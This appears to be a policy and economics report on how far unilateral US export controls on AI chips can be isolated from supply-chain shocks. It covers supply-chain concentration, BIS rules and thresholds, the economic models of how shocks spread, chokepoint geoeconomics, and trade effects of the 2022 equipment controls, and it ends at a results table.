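# How far one country's controls on AI computing power can be isolated from shocks in the chip supply chain

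## AI chips, the countries that make them, and the rules that restrict them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised processors, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. No country makes these processors alone. American firms design most of them, a Taiwanese firm manufactures most of them with Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and South Korean firms supply most of their memory.

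Since 2022 the United States has used its position in the chip supply chain to limit the compute that Chinese organisations can obtain. It has relied largely on unilateral controls, which one jurisdiction imposes without the agreement of the others in the supply chain. These controls work through factories outside the imposing government's jurisdiction, so an earthquake in Taiwan, a shortage of memory chips or a new licence rule in Beijing can change what they achieve and who bears their financial cost. How far a government can isolate its rules from such events depends first on who controls each stage of production.

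### From design software to data centre

The H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, contains about 80 billion transistors. Engineers cannot lay out that many by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can make. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of three suppliers at over 85%: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, part of the German group Siemens. Chip factories require particular tools for the final checks, and a designer who replaces one tool must run all the later steps again. Design takes 12 to 24 months for recent generations, and an error in the finished silicon costs $50 million to $100 million and adds 6 to 12 months. EDA is a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that buyers have no quick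 substitute.

Nvidia designs the data-centre GPUs that are by far the most widely used chips for AI work, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Its American rival AMD sold a chip in 2025 that outperformed Nvidia's best by 12% in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, but customers did not switch in large numbers, partly because so much existing software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips for their own data centres. The leading Chinese designer is Huawei. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity equalled 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% by 2027.

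A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers with light, a step known as lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the latest EUV machines, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* from the Washington think tank CSIS. ASML depends on two German firms, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. The machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

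Materials come from a wider range of countries. Japanese firms lead in silicon wafers (Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO) and are leading makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating exposed during lithography (JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo). Factories also use helium, which is mostly a by-product of natural gas production, and chipmaking machines contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, most of which China refines.

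Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the H100. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China. These shares cover both old and new generations of chip, so they are only a rough guide to AI processors. Fewer firms make 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) lists them as TSMC, Samsung and the American firm Intel. A customer who wanted to switch foundries would also need to find one with spare capacity, and TSMC's lines for the 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre generations, which make most AI processors, were fully booked in the second quarter.

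The H100 reads its data from 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The processor cannot run at full speed without it. Three firms make nearly all HBM. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64%. China's CXMT held 10% of the market for ordinary memory (DRAM), up from 4% a year earlier, but it does not appear in the HBM ranking.

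Packaging joins the processor and the memory. TSMC mounts both on a thin slab of silicon that carries signals between them, a process it calls CoWoS. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do similar work. The Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build most of the servers. Dell and Supermicro are among the American companies that sell them. Server assembly is the easiest stage to move because many firms compete in it and run plants in several countries.

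| Stage | Main holders | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (Germany) | Over 85% together, Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Huawei's capacity 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole supplier, CSIS |
| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Few suppliers for each type of machine |
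| Wafers and photoresist | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Japanese firms lead |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of foundry revenue, Q2 2026, TrendForce |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18%, Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | TSMC leads for AI processors |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Many firms, the weakest chokepoint |

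The United States is strong in chip design and design software and has a partial position in equipment and memory. It depends on foreign companies for EUV lithography and leading-edge fabrication. CSIS quotes an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer.

### Export controls

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. Its legal authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

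An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy, so a licence requirement is not necessarily a ban. For AI chips, BIS (2023) set a presumption of denial for shipments to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. For other destinations it presumed approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The same listed chip can therefore be unobtainable or readily available depending on how BIS reviews applications, and a government can loosen a control considerably without changing the list.

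Some controls apply to particular items and others to how items are used. BIS keeps a numbered list of goods and technologies, which has included advanced AI chips under number 3A090 since October 2022. That month, BIS also began to require licences for items bound for the production of advanced chips in China, defined as logic chips of 16 nanometres or below, DRAM of 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory of 128 layers or more. It required US citizens and companies to obtain a licence before supporting such production, even if the goods involved were wholly foreign.

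The Entity List names companies, people and institutions that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to send them goods covered by US export rules. Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura are on the list.

US export controls reach a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese designer only because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign seller needs a US licence if an item meets two conditions. The item, or the equipment that made it, must be the direct product of US technology or software, and the rule must cover that kind of item or its destination. Nearly all advanced chips meet the first condition, because leading factories use American machines and designers use American software. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to certain foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any amount of US-origin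 integrated circuits. CSIS interprets "US-origin" here to include chips made with American machines, which would cover effectively every chip in the world.

Other governments have narrower powers than the United States. CSIS finds no meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule among US allies, although the Netherlands and Japan both used their own laws in 2023 to require licences for chipmaking equipment. China has moved closer to the American model. It has passed at least five economic-security laws since 2020, and a regulation in October 2024 created its own version of the US Entity List.

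The United States still depends on foreign cooperation despite its jurisdiction over foreign goods. A US official told Reuters after the October 2022 rules that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides whether a processor falls under the rules mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

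MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention that counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number processed. If a chip handles several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest score.

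A processor that performs 500 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000, roughly that of an H100. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that about 750 H100 or H200 chips total 12 million TPP, or 16,000 each.

The top control tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could avoid the top tier by splitting a powerful processor into several smaller chips, each below 4,800 TPP.

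TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has the same score as the H100 but has more and faster HBM, which matters a lot for running large models. BIS began to restrict HBM in December 2024 with a separate limit on memory bandwidth per square millimetre, but this limit applies to memory sold on its own, not to stacks already packaged with a processor.

### Compute-use rules

A compute-use rule governs what computing power may be used for, by whom or in what quantity, and it can apply to chips that have already arrived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why regulators target compute rather than data or algorithms: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and regulators can count operations.

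The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no ceiling on training. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a threshold and cloud companies to report large computing clusters, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures the companies supplied, and Ansari finds no independent technical way to check them in either jurisdiction.

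The two families now overlap, because a BIS rule of November 2026 is an export control triggered by how chips are used. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner changes whom they serve.

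### Main US measures since October 2022

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment, along with American support for advanced chip production there.
- **October 2023:** BIS revises the chip thresholds and extends licence requirements to more countries and more equipment. In the same month President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
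- **December 2024:** BIS adds 140 companies to the Entity List, widens the foreign direct product rule and restricts HBM.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips and the weights of some AI models, and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule for chip factories.
- **April 2025:** The US government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, to China.
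- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **September 2025:** BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by 50% or more, known as the affiliates rule.
- **December 2025:** The US government agrees to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in return for 25% of the sales.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves applications to sell chips of the H200's class to China to case-by-case review.
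- **November 2026:** BIS issues the rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Shocks and isolation

A shock is a sudden change in supply, demand or policy that the affected firms did not plan for. Physical shocks, such as earthquakes and wars, destroy factories or cut off their supplies. Market shocks are abrupt shortages or gluts. The memory market was going through one in 2026, when Counterpoint Research estimated that the DRAM market in the second quarter was 385% larger than a year earlier. Policy shocks are government actions that another country did not expect, such as a new licence rule, tariff or embargo.

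These kinds of shock can overlap, since a war may bring an embargo, but they end differently. A government can withdraw a rule in a day, while a new chip factory takes years to build. One country's control is also a policy shock to another, sometimes deliberately. BIS gave little notice of its October 2022 rule and later explained that a six-month delay could have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

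In this report, "isolation" means how well a unilateral control holds up when a shock occurs, judged by three questions. This is not an established term.

A rule's effect during a shock is the difference between the compute the restricted party has and the compute it would have had under the same shock without the rule. Rules lose some of their effect over time even without a shock. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. Only the loss that a shock causes or speeds up is evidence that the rule was not isolated from the shock.

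A control can impose costs on the government's own exporters, on allies and on users in countries with no part in the dispute, as well as on its target. These costs include lost sales, higher prices, retaliation and compliance work. Firms' caution also spreads them. One commenter on the October 2022 rule told BIS that firms unsure of its meaning would "over-comply" and stop lawful trade. BIS denied that the rule was too complex for most firms to understand, though it simplified the chip thresholds a year later.

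A rule counts as changed if a government amends it, suspends it, adds exemptions or decides not to enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). A change bears on isolation only if a shock prompted it, because governments also rewrite rules when technology has moved on or a new administration disagrees with the old one.

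## How shocks and restrictions spread through a shared chip market

A shock in one country reaches others by changing what buyers can get and what they pay for it. How far it spreads depends mainly on how easily buyers can replace whatever has become scarce.

### Why losing a cheap input can stop an expensive product

Economists measure how easily buyers can replace one input with another using the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is high, a small rise in one input's price makes buyers switch to the other. When it is zero, they use the inputs in fixed proportions at any price, as a carmaker fits four wheels to every car.

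Suppose an input normally makes up 10% of a product's cost. A disruption removes part of it, while the maker still has the usual amount of everything else. The standard formula for output, as a share of its normal level, is:

output = [a × m<sup>(θ−1)/θ</sup> + (1 − a)]<sup>θ/(θ−1)</sup>

Here a is the input's normal share of cost (0.1 in this example), m is the fraction of the input that remains, and θ is the elasticity of substitution. At θ = 1 the formula becomes m<sup>a</sup>, and at θ = 0 output equals m.

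| Elasticity of substitution (θ) | Output lost if half the input disappears | Output lost if all of it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 19% |
| 1 | 7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |

When the elasticity is 1 or lower, losing the whole input stops production, even though the input was only a tenth of the cost. A partial loss does more damage when the elasticity is lower.

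AI processors are close to the bottom row in the short run. Nvidia fixed the amount of HBM in an H100 when it designed the chip, and a factory cannot make up for missing memory by adding more silicon. Designers can plan the next chip around a scarce part, but a new design takes a year or two. The same reasoning also applies to cheap supplies such as photoresist, because a lithography line cannot run without it.

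### What disasters reveal about supply chains

Natural disasters are useful for measuring these effects because they strike some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to business. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 major disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, including hurricanes, blizzards, floods and earthquakes. Each lasted less than 30 days and caused more than $1 billion of damage in 2013 dollars. American accounting rules require listed companies to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could see who supplied whom. They compared sales growth at companies whose suppliers were hit by a disaster with sales growth at other companies. They excluded supplier-customer pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, because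 the same disaster might have hit both.

When a disaster hit a company's supplier, the company's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with average growth of about 10%, even though suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. Customers did not make up the lost sales later, and their share prices fell by about 1%. A company's sales did not change when a disaster hit a firm that had supplied it in other years but not at the time, which makes it unlikely that the disasters had simply reduced demand everywhere.

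Customers' sales fell significantly only when the stricken supplier made a specialized product. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured this by whether the supplier's industry sold differentiated goods, whether the supplier spent heavily on research, and whether it held many patents. Makers of EUV machines, HBM and chip design software fit all three. The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, because a company that cannot finish its product orders less of everything else. A shortage of HBM would reduce orders for packaging and server assembly in the same way. Across the whole sample, every $1 of sales that suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers.

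The sample covers listed companies and suppliers with at least one dominant customer, although a second set of supply links gave similar results. In a column for VoxEU, the two economists wrote that their findings could plausibly extend to strikes and management turnover. It is less certain that the findings extend to export controls, because controls can last for years and give firms longer to adapt than they have after a storm.

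Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced a single shock through several links of the chain. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami devastated the north-east coast of Japan and caused the failure of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. The four worst-affected prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth was 2.2 percentage points lower than a year earlier. Based on their share of output, that should have reduced national growth by about 0.1 points (2.2 × 0.046), but national growth fell by about 0.4 points.

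To find out how much of the difference came through supply chains, Carvalho and colleagues used a credit agency's records on roughly half of Japan's firms. For firms outside the four prefectures, they counted the supply-chain links separating each one from the disaster area. They then compared the sales growth of closer firms with that of firms five or more links away.

| Links from the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, customers' side | Fall in sales growth, suppliers' side |
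|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

The groups had grown at similar rates in the year before the earthquake. The pattern also appeared in western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and had no serious power shortage, and it disappeared when the economists assigned supply links at random. The effect one link away was smaller for firms with a single plant, at 2.3 points in both directions, so some of the larger figures may reflect direct damage to branch plants.

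Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off Japan's growth, and that the loss would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. These figures are less certain than the firm-level results because they depend on the model and on a rough estimate of how much capital the disaster destroyed.

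The results on the suppliers' side matter for export controls because a control that prevents a Chinese chip factory from expanding also reduces what the factory buys from Japanese and European firms that no government meant to punish.

Buyers can also substitute between inputs more easily over time. Carvalho and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.18 between inputs from different suppliers over one year. They cite Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, who found 0.20 to 0.62 over a quarter, and Peter and Ruane, who found 4.7 to 8 over seven years in Indian factories. The studies define inputs differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a sudden cut in supply does most of its damage before buyers can find alternatives.

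### Why an industry's size is a poor guide to its importance

Hulten's theorem (1978) seems to imply that shocks to small industries cannot do much harm to the economy. Under the theorem, if an industry becomes 10% less productive, GDP falls by 10% of that industry's sales. Electricity generation and Walmart each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so equal shocks to the two should do equal damage.

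Most people would expect a failure of the electricity supply to do more damage than a failure at Walmart. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) showed that the theorem is exact only for very small shocks. When an input is hard to replace, its price rises proportionally more than its quantity falls, so buyers spend a growing share of their money on it and each further loss does more damage than the last. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.2, losing half the input raises its share of the product's cost from 10% to 64%. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi found that this correction almost tripled the estimated loss of world output, from 0.23% to 0.61%.

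Losing one firm usually does less harm than losing an industry because, as Baqaee and Farhi note, firms within an industry tend to be good substitutes for each other even when industries are not. Substitution is harder at chokepoints. If one of the three HBM makers stopped production, the other two could make up the loss only as fast as they could add capacity. ASML has no rival in the latest EUV machines, so losing it would be equivalent to losing a whole industry.

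### How much prices rise when supply falls

Prices carry a shock to buyers who never dealt with the stricken supplier. Suppose a shock removes a fraction σ of the world's supply of a chip. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the remaining producers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases. If the price rises by a fraction p, producers add about εp and buyers give up about ηp. Together these must close the gap:

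εp + ηp = σ, so p = σ / (ε + η)

If σ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and η is 0.3, the price rises by 0.1 / 0.5, or about 20%. Producers replace 4 of the 10 percentage points of lost supply, and buyers go without the other 6. The formula is an approximation for small changes. With constant elasticities, the exact rise is 23%.

These values are illustrative, not estimates for AI chips. Low elasticities are reasonable in the short run, because a new chip factory takes years to build and a developer in the middle of a project still needs its processors. If both elasticities were 1, as they might be after several years, the same loss would raise the price by only 5%.

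If a government restricts equipment sales to a country whose factories export chips, it may reduce the world's chip supply. In a single world market, its own companies then pay more for chips, along with everyone else.

### Leakage when one jurisdiction uses fewer chips

A government can also reduce demand, for example by limiting how much compute its companies may use for training. Lower demand reduces the world price, so buyers elsewhere use more. Leakage is the share of the original cut that this extra use offsets.

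Let Q be world use, C the cut at home, and φ the rest of the world's share of use. If the price falls by a fraction p, producers reduce output by εpQ, while foreign buyers increase their use by ηφpQ. The fall in output must equal the home cut minus the foreign increase:

εpQ = C − ηφpQ, so p = C / [Q(ε + ηφ)]

Dividing the foreign increase by the home cut gives leakage:

L = ηφ / (ε + ηφ)

Suppose the world uses 100 chips, the rest of the world uses half of them, and one jurisdiction cuts its own use by 10.

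| Supply elasticity (ε) | Demand elasticity (η) | Rest of world's share (φ) | Chips that move abroad | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4% |

When supply is fixed, all 10 chips move to buyers elsewhere and world use does not change. This is roughly the case for chips already made. When producers respond to the lower price by making fewer chips, the cut has a lasting effect on the total. Leakage is higher for a jurisdiction with a small share of world use, because more buyers elsewhere can absorb what it gives up.

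If every chip moves abroad, a country's limit on AI computing power fails if it was meant to slow AI development worldwide, but it still works if it was meant to save electricity at home.

Leakage from an export control works differently, because the government wants other buyers to get the chips but not the target country. The control leaks when the target buys from firms in other countries. Suppose the controlling country's firms make 90 of the world's 100 chips, other countries make 10, and the target normally buys 20. After a ban, the target can get at most 10 chips, even if the other countries' firms stop selling to everyone else. If other countries made 30 chips, the target could buy all 20 from them. Their former customers would then buy from the controlling country, and the ban would do little more than change who buys from whom.

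In this model, a unilateral export control works only if uncontrolled sellers are too small to supply the target. That condition holds better for AI processors than for some of the chipmaking equipment that BIS restricted in 2022, because Huawei's capacity is small and foreign equipment makers could replace the lost American sales.

### Export controls in a shortage and in a glut

Suppose an exporter can make 100 chips a quarter and keeps its price steady. Its government bans sales to a country that had ordered 20. If the exporter had orders for 130 chips in total, orders for 110 remain and it still sells all 100 it can make. If it had orders for 110, it sells 90 instead of 100. If it had orders for only 90, it sells 70, so its sales fall by the full 20.

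So the model predicts that a control costs the exporter almost nothing in a shortage, because the next customer in the queue buys the denied chips. In a glut there is no queue, so the exporter loses sales and profit and has more reason to lobby for a looser rule. The control should also be less effective in a glut, because foreign rivals have idle capacity and would welcome the target as a customer, whereas in a shortage their own lines are full.

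This prediction comes from a simple model whose assumptions the chip market only partly meets. The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is one test of the prediction.

The example assumes that the exporter leaves customers waiting instead of raising its price until orders match its capacity. If it did raise the price that far, every remaining buyer willing to pay that price would already have its chips, so the exporter would have to lower the price to sell the chips denied to the target country. With fixed output and a demand elasticity of 1, losing a buyer of 20 chips out of 100 would cut the price by 20%. With an elasticity of 4, the price would fall by about 5%. The prediction therefore requires a real backlog or many buyers who would purchase at a slightly lower price. A ban also creates a second, higher price in the target country, which gives people a reason to smuggle chips.

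Customers do not treat AI chips as interchangeable, as AMD found when it tried to win buyers away from Nvidia. This helps the control stay effective, because denied chips are harder to replace than in the model, which assumes all chips are identical. But an exporter with a stock of chips such as the H20, made for the banned market, could lose money even during a shortage.

**No long contracts.** Many buyers agree on quantities and prices in advance. Suppose a fraction k of the market is under contract, sellers honour those contracts in full, and neither side adjusts the contracted amounts. The rest of the market then has to absorb the whole shock:

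p = σ / [(1 − k)(ε + η)]

If half the market in the earlier example is under contract, the price for everyone else rises by about 40% instead of 20%. Contracts protect the companies that hold them and concentrate the shortage on the others, which are often smaller. In a glut, the exporter's losses can be delayed until its contracts expire, so pressure to relax a control may come later than the model implies.

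With a large backlog, the formulas still predict the direction of the effect reasonably well after these corrections, but not its size, so a government could not use them to forecast what a control would cost.

A shortage can also lead governments to impose new restrictions. *When Shortages Lead to Export Restrictions* (Sabogal De La Pava, Tucker and Song, 2026) examines this in medicines. Bulgarian rules allow an export ban on a drug if its availability stays below 65% of domestic demand for a month, and in 2024 Bulgaria banned exports of insulin and children's antibiotics. In the paper's model, a group of countries stops exporting a drug once projected world supply falls below a set share of its normal level. If that share is 80%, a disaster that removes 15% of supply leaves trade open, while one that removes 25% triggers the bans and creates a second, larger shortage for importers. Governments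 rarely face the same urgency over chips, but one that already licenses chip exports could worsen a shortage just as suddenly by approving fewer licences.

### Chokepoints as a source of power

These market models treat a control as just a loss of supply or demand, but governments also threaten controls to change how others behave. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* why only a few states can do this. They argued that many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest, contrary to a common view that globalisation would spread economic power among many countries.

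According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs two things to turn a hub into a weapon: effective legal authority over the hub, and domestic institutions and norms that allow it to use that authority. It can then gather information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, and deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main examples are American campaigns against terrorism and nuclear proliferation.

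The Netherlands has authority over ASML but no close equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so it has little say over the chips that other countries make with ASML's machines. The United States makes few of the most advanced chips, but the foreign direct product rule extends its control to foreign factories. Licence applications also give the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) information about who is trying to buy what.

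How much a state can demand depends on more than its position in a network. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that the power of a dominant country, or hegemon, comes from its ability to combine threats across separate relationships. A foreign company might accept losing one American supplier rather than obey, but it is less likely to refuse if it would also lose its design software, its American customers and its access to dollar payments. The hegemon can then demand costly actions such as higher prices, import restrictions or political concessions.

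Their later paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), traces this power to the same forces that make trade worthwhile. Specialisation and large scale make the main supplier cheap and good, which leaves every alternative a poor substitute. Smaller countries can protect themselves by reducing their dependence, which the economists call anti-coercion policy. One country can gain by doing so, but when many do it without coordinating, world trade and finance break up more than is efficient.

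In the same project, Clayton and colleagues estimated that American power rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. They also found that a hegemon's power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input. The earlier example product, with an elasticity of 0.2, illustrates this. If a hegemon can withhold half of an input, the target loses 20% of its output. If it can withhold three-quarters, the loss is 56%, and if it can withhold everything, production stops. A target that builds an alternative source for a quarter of its needs therefore cuts its worst possible loss from 100% to 56%. For the same reason, they argue that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs, with little overall damage to trade.

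A hegemon must also decide whom to threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) compares pressure on companies with pressure on governments. A company weighs only its own costs in deciding whether to comply, and those can be much smaller than the value of its compliance to the hegemon. Pressure on a government loses some of this advantage, but the government may be able to influence companies that the hegemon cannot reach directly. American chip policy uses both methods. The foreign direct product rule applies to foreign companies, while Washington also urges allied governments to impose their own export controls. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) lists this pressure on allies among its examples of economic leverage.

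### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

A common objection is that a government weakens a chokepoint by using it. A ban gives the target's own suppliers a guaranteed market, and the revenue pays for research and practice they would otherwise lack. Companies and governments elsewhere may also look for alternatives in case they are banned next. If power falls as steeply as Clayton and colleagues estimate, even a modest alternative supply would remove much of the government's advantage.

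Leaving the chokepoint unused also has a drawback, because the target can buy freely in the meantime. Replacement may be slow. Huawei's capacity could grow and still fall further behind Nvidia's, as the estimate for 2027 implies. Ordinary memory chips look easier to replace, because they are closer to a standard product, and China's CXMT has gained market share quickly. Only the part of Chinese chipmakers' growth that the controls caused counts against the controls, and that part is hard to estimate because China had its own reasons to support domestic chipmakers.

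A control's value therefore depends partly on timing. It can be worthwhile if the restricting government needs it to work for three years and the target needs ten to build a substitute. A supply shock can shorten those ten years, because high prices during a shortage give new producers money and customers, and their factories keep running after prices fall. The government would then face a glut, with exporters asking for relief, just as the target gained a working alternative.

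## The 2022 US controls on chipmaking equipment

Chinese chipmakers depend on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. When BIS restricted American machines in October 2022, the Dutch government already kept ASML's most advanced models out of China, but neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had agreed to restrict the rest. Chinese buyers could therefore buy much of what American firms could no longer sell them from Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

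### What the rule barred and why Washington acted alone

The October 2022 licence requirements covered American help with making advanced chips in China as well as goods, so an American engineer needed a licence to repair even a Japanese machine in a factory making those chips. BIS also added some chipmaking machines to its list of controlled goods, so American companies needed a licence to ship them to China. Factories that made only older chips, such as those used in cars and household appliances, could still buy unlisted American machines.

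The US government had long been content to stay a few generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022, before the rule was issued, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called instead for "as large of a lead as possible", as CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* recounts.

The United States usually agreed such controls with its allies through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries maintain common lists of goods with both civilian and military uses. According to CSIS, adding an item requires every member's consent and can take up to three years. Russia is a member, and the founding document rules out measures directed against a particular state. Japan and the Netherlands had built their own export laws around these lists. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to act before Chinese buyers could stockpile equipment.

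Washington expected to bring its allies in later. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

### What happened to trade

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates how the US controls changed exports to China. It takes the date and product coverage of each control from Global Trade Alert, a database of government trade measures. It matches these to monthly United Nations export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. The data cover 17 categories of equipment, 13 of chips and 2 of wafers. The study leaves out additions to the Entity List because these do not apply to China as a whole.

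They identified four rounds of controls. The June 2020 and August 2022 rounds affected only chips. The October 2022 and November 2023 rounds each affected 5 equipment categories and 11 chip categories. The November 2023 round was when BIS's October 2023 revision took effect.

Exports of a machine to China might rise for reasons unrelated to the US rule, either because demand for the machine is growing everywhere or because China is buying more of every product. Bonnet and colleagues used a triple difference to remove both kinds of growth, which a simple before-and-after comparison would include in the estimated effect. Suppose that European sales of a restricted machine double to China and rise by 25% to other countries, while sales of unrestricted products rise by 20% to China and do not change elsewhere. The estimated effect is then (2 / 1.25) / 1.2 = 1.33, a rise of 33%.

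In practice, a single regression makes this comparison for all exporters, products and months, and it can include months of zero trade. Its coefficient β corresponds to a percentage effect of e<sup>β</sup> − 1. For equipment from the six exporters other than the United States, β was 0.508, a rise of 66.2%.

| Exports to China of products under US control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21.6% |
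| Equipment from the United States | No significant change |
| Chips from the other six exporters | No significant change |
| Equipment from the other six exporters | +66.2% |
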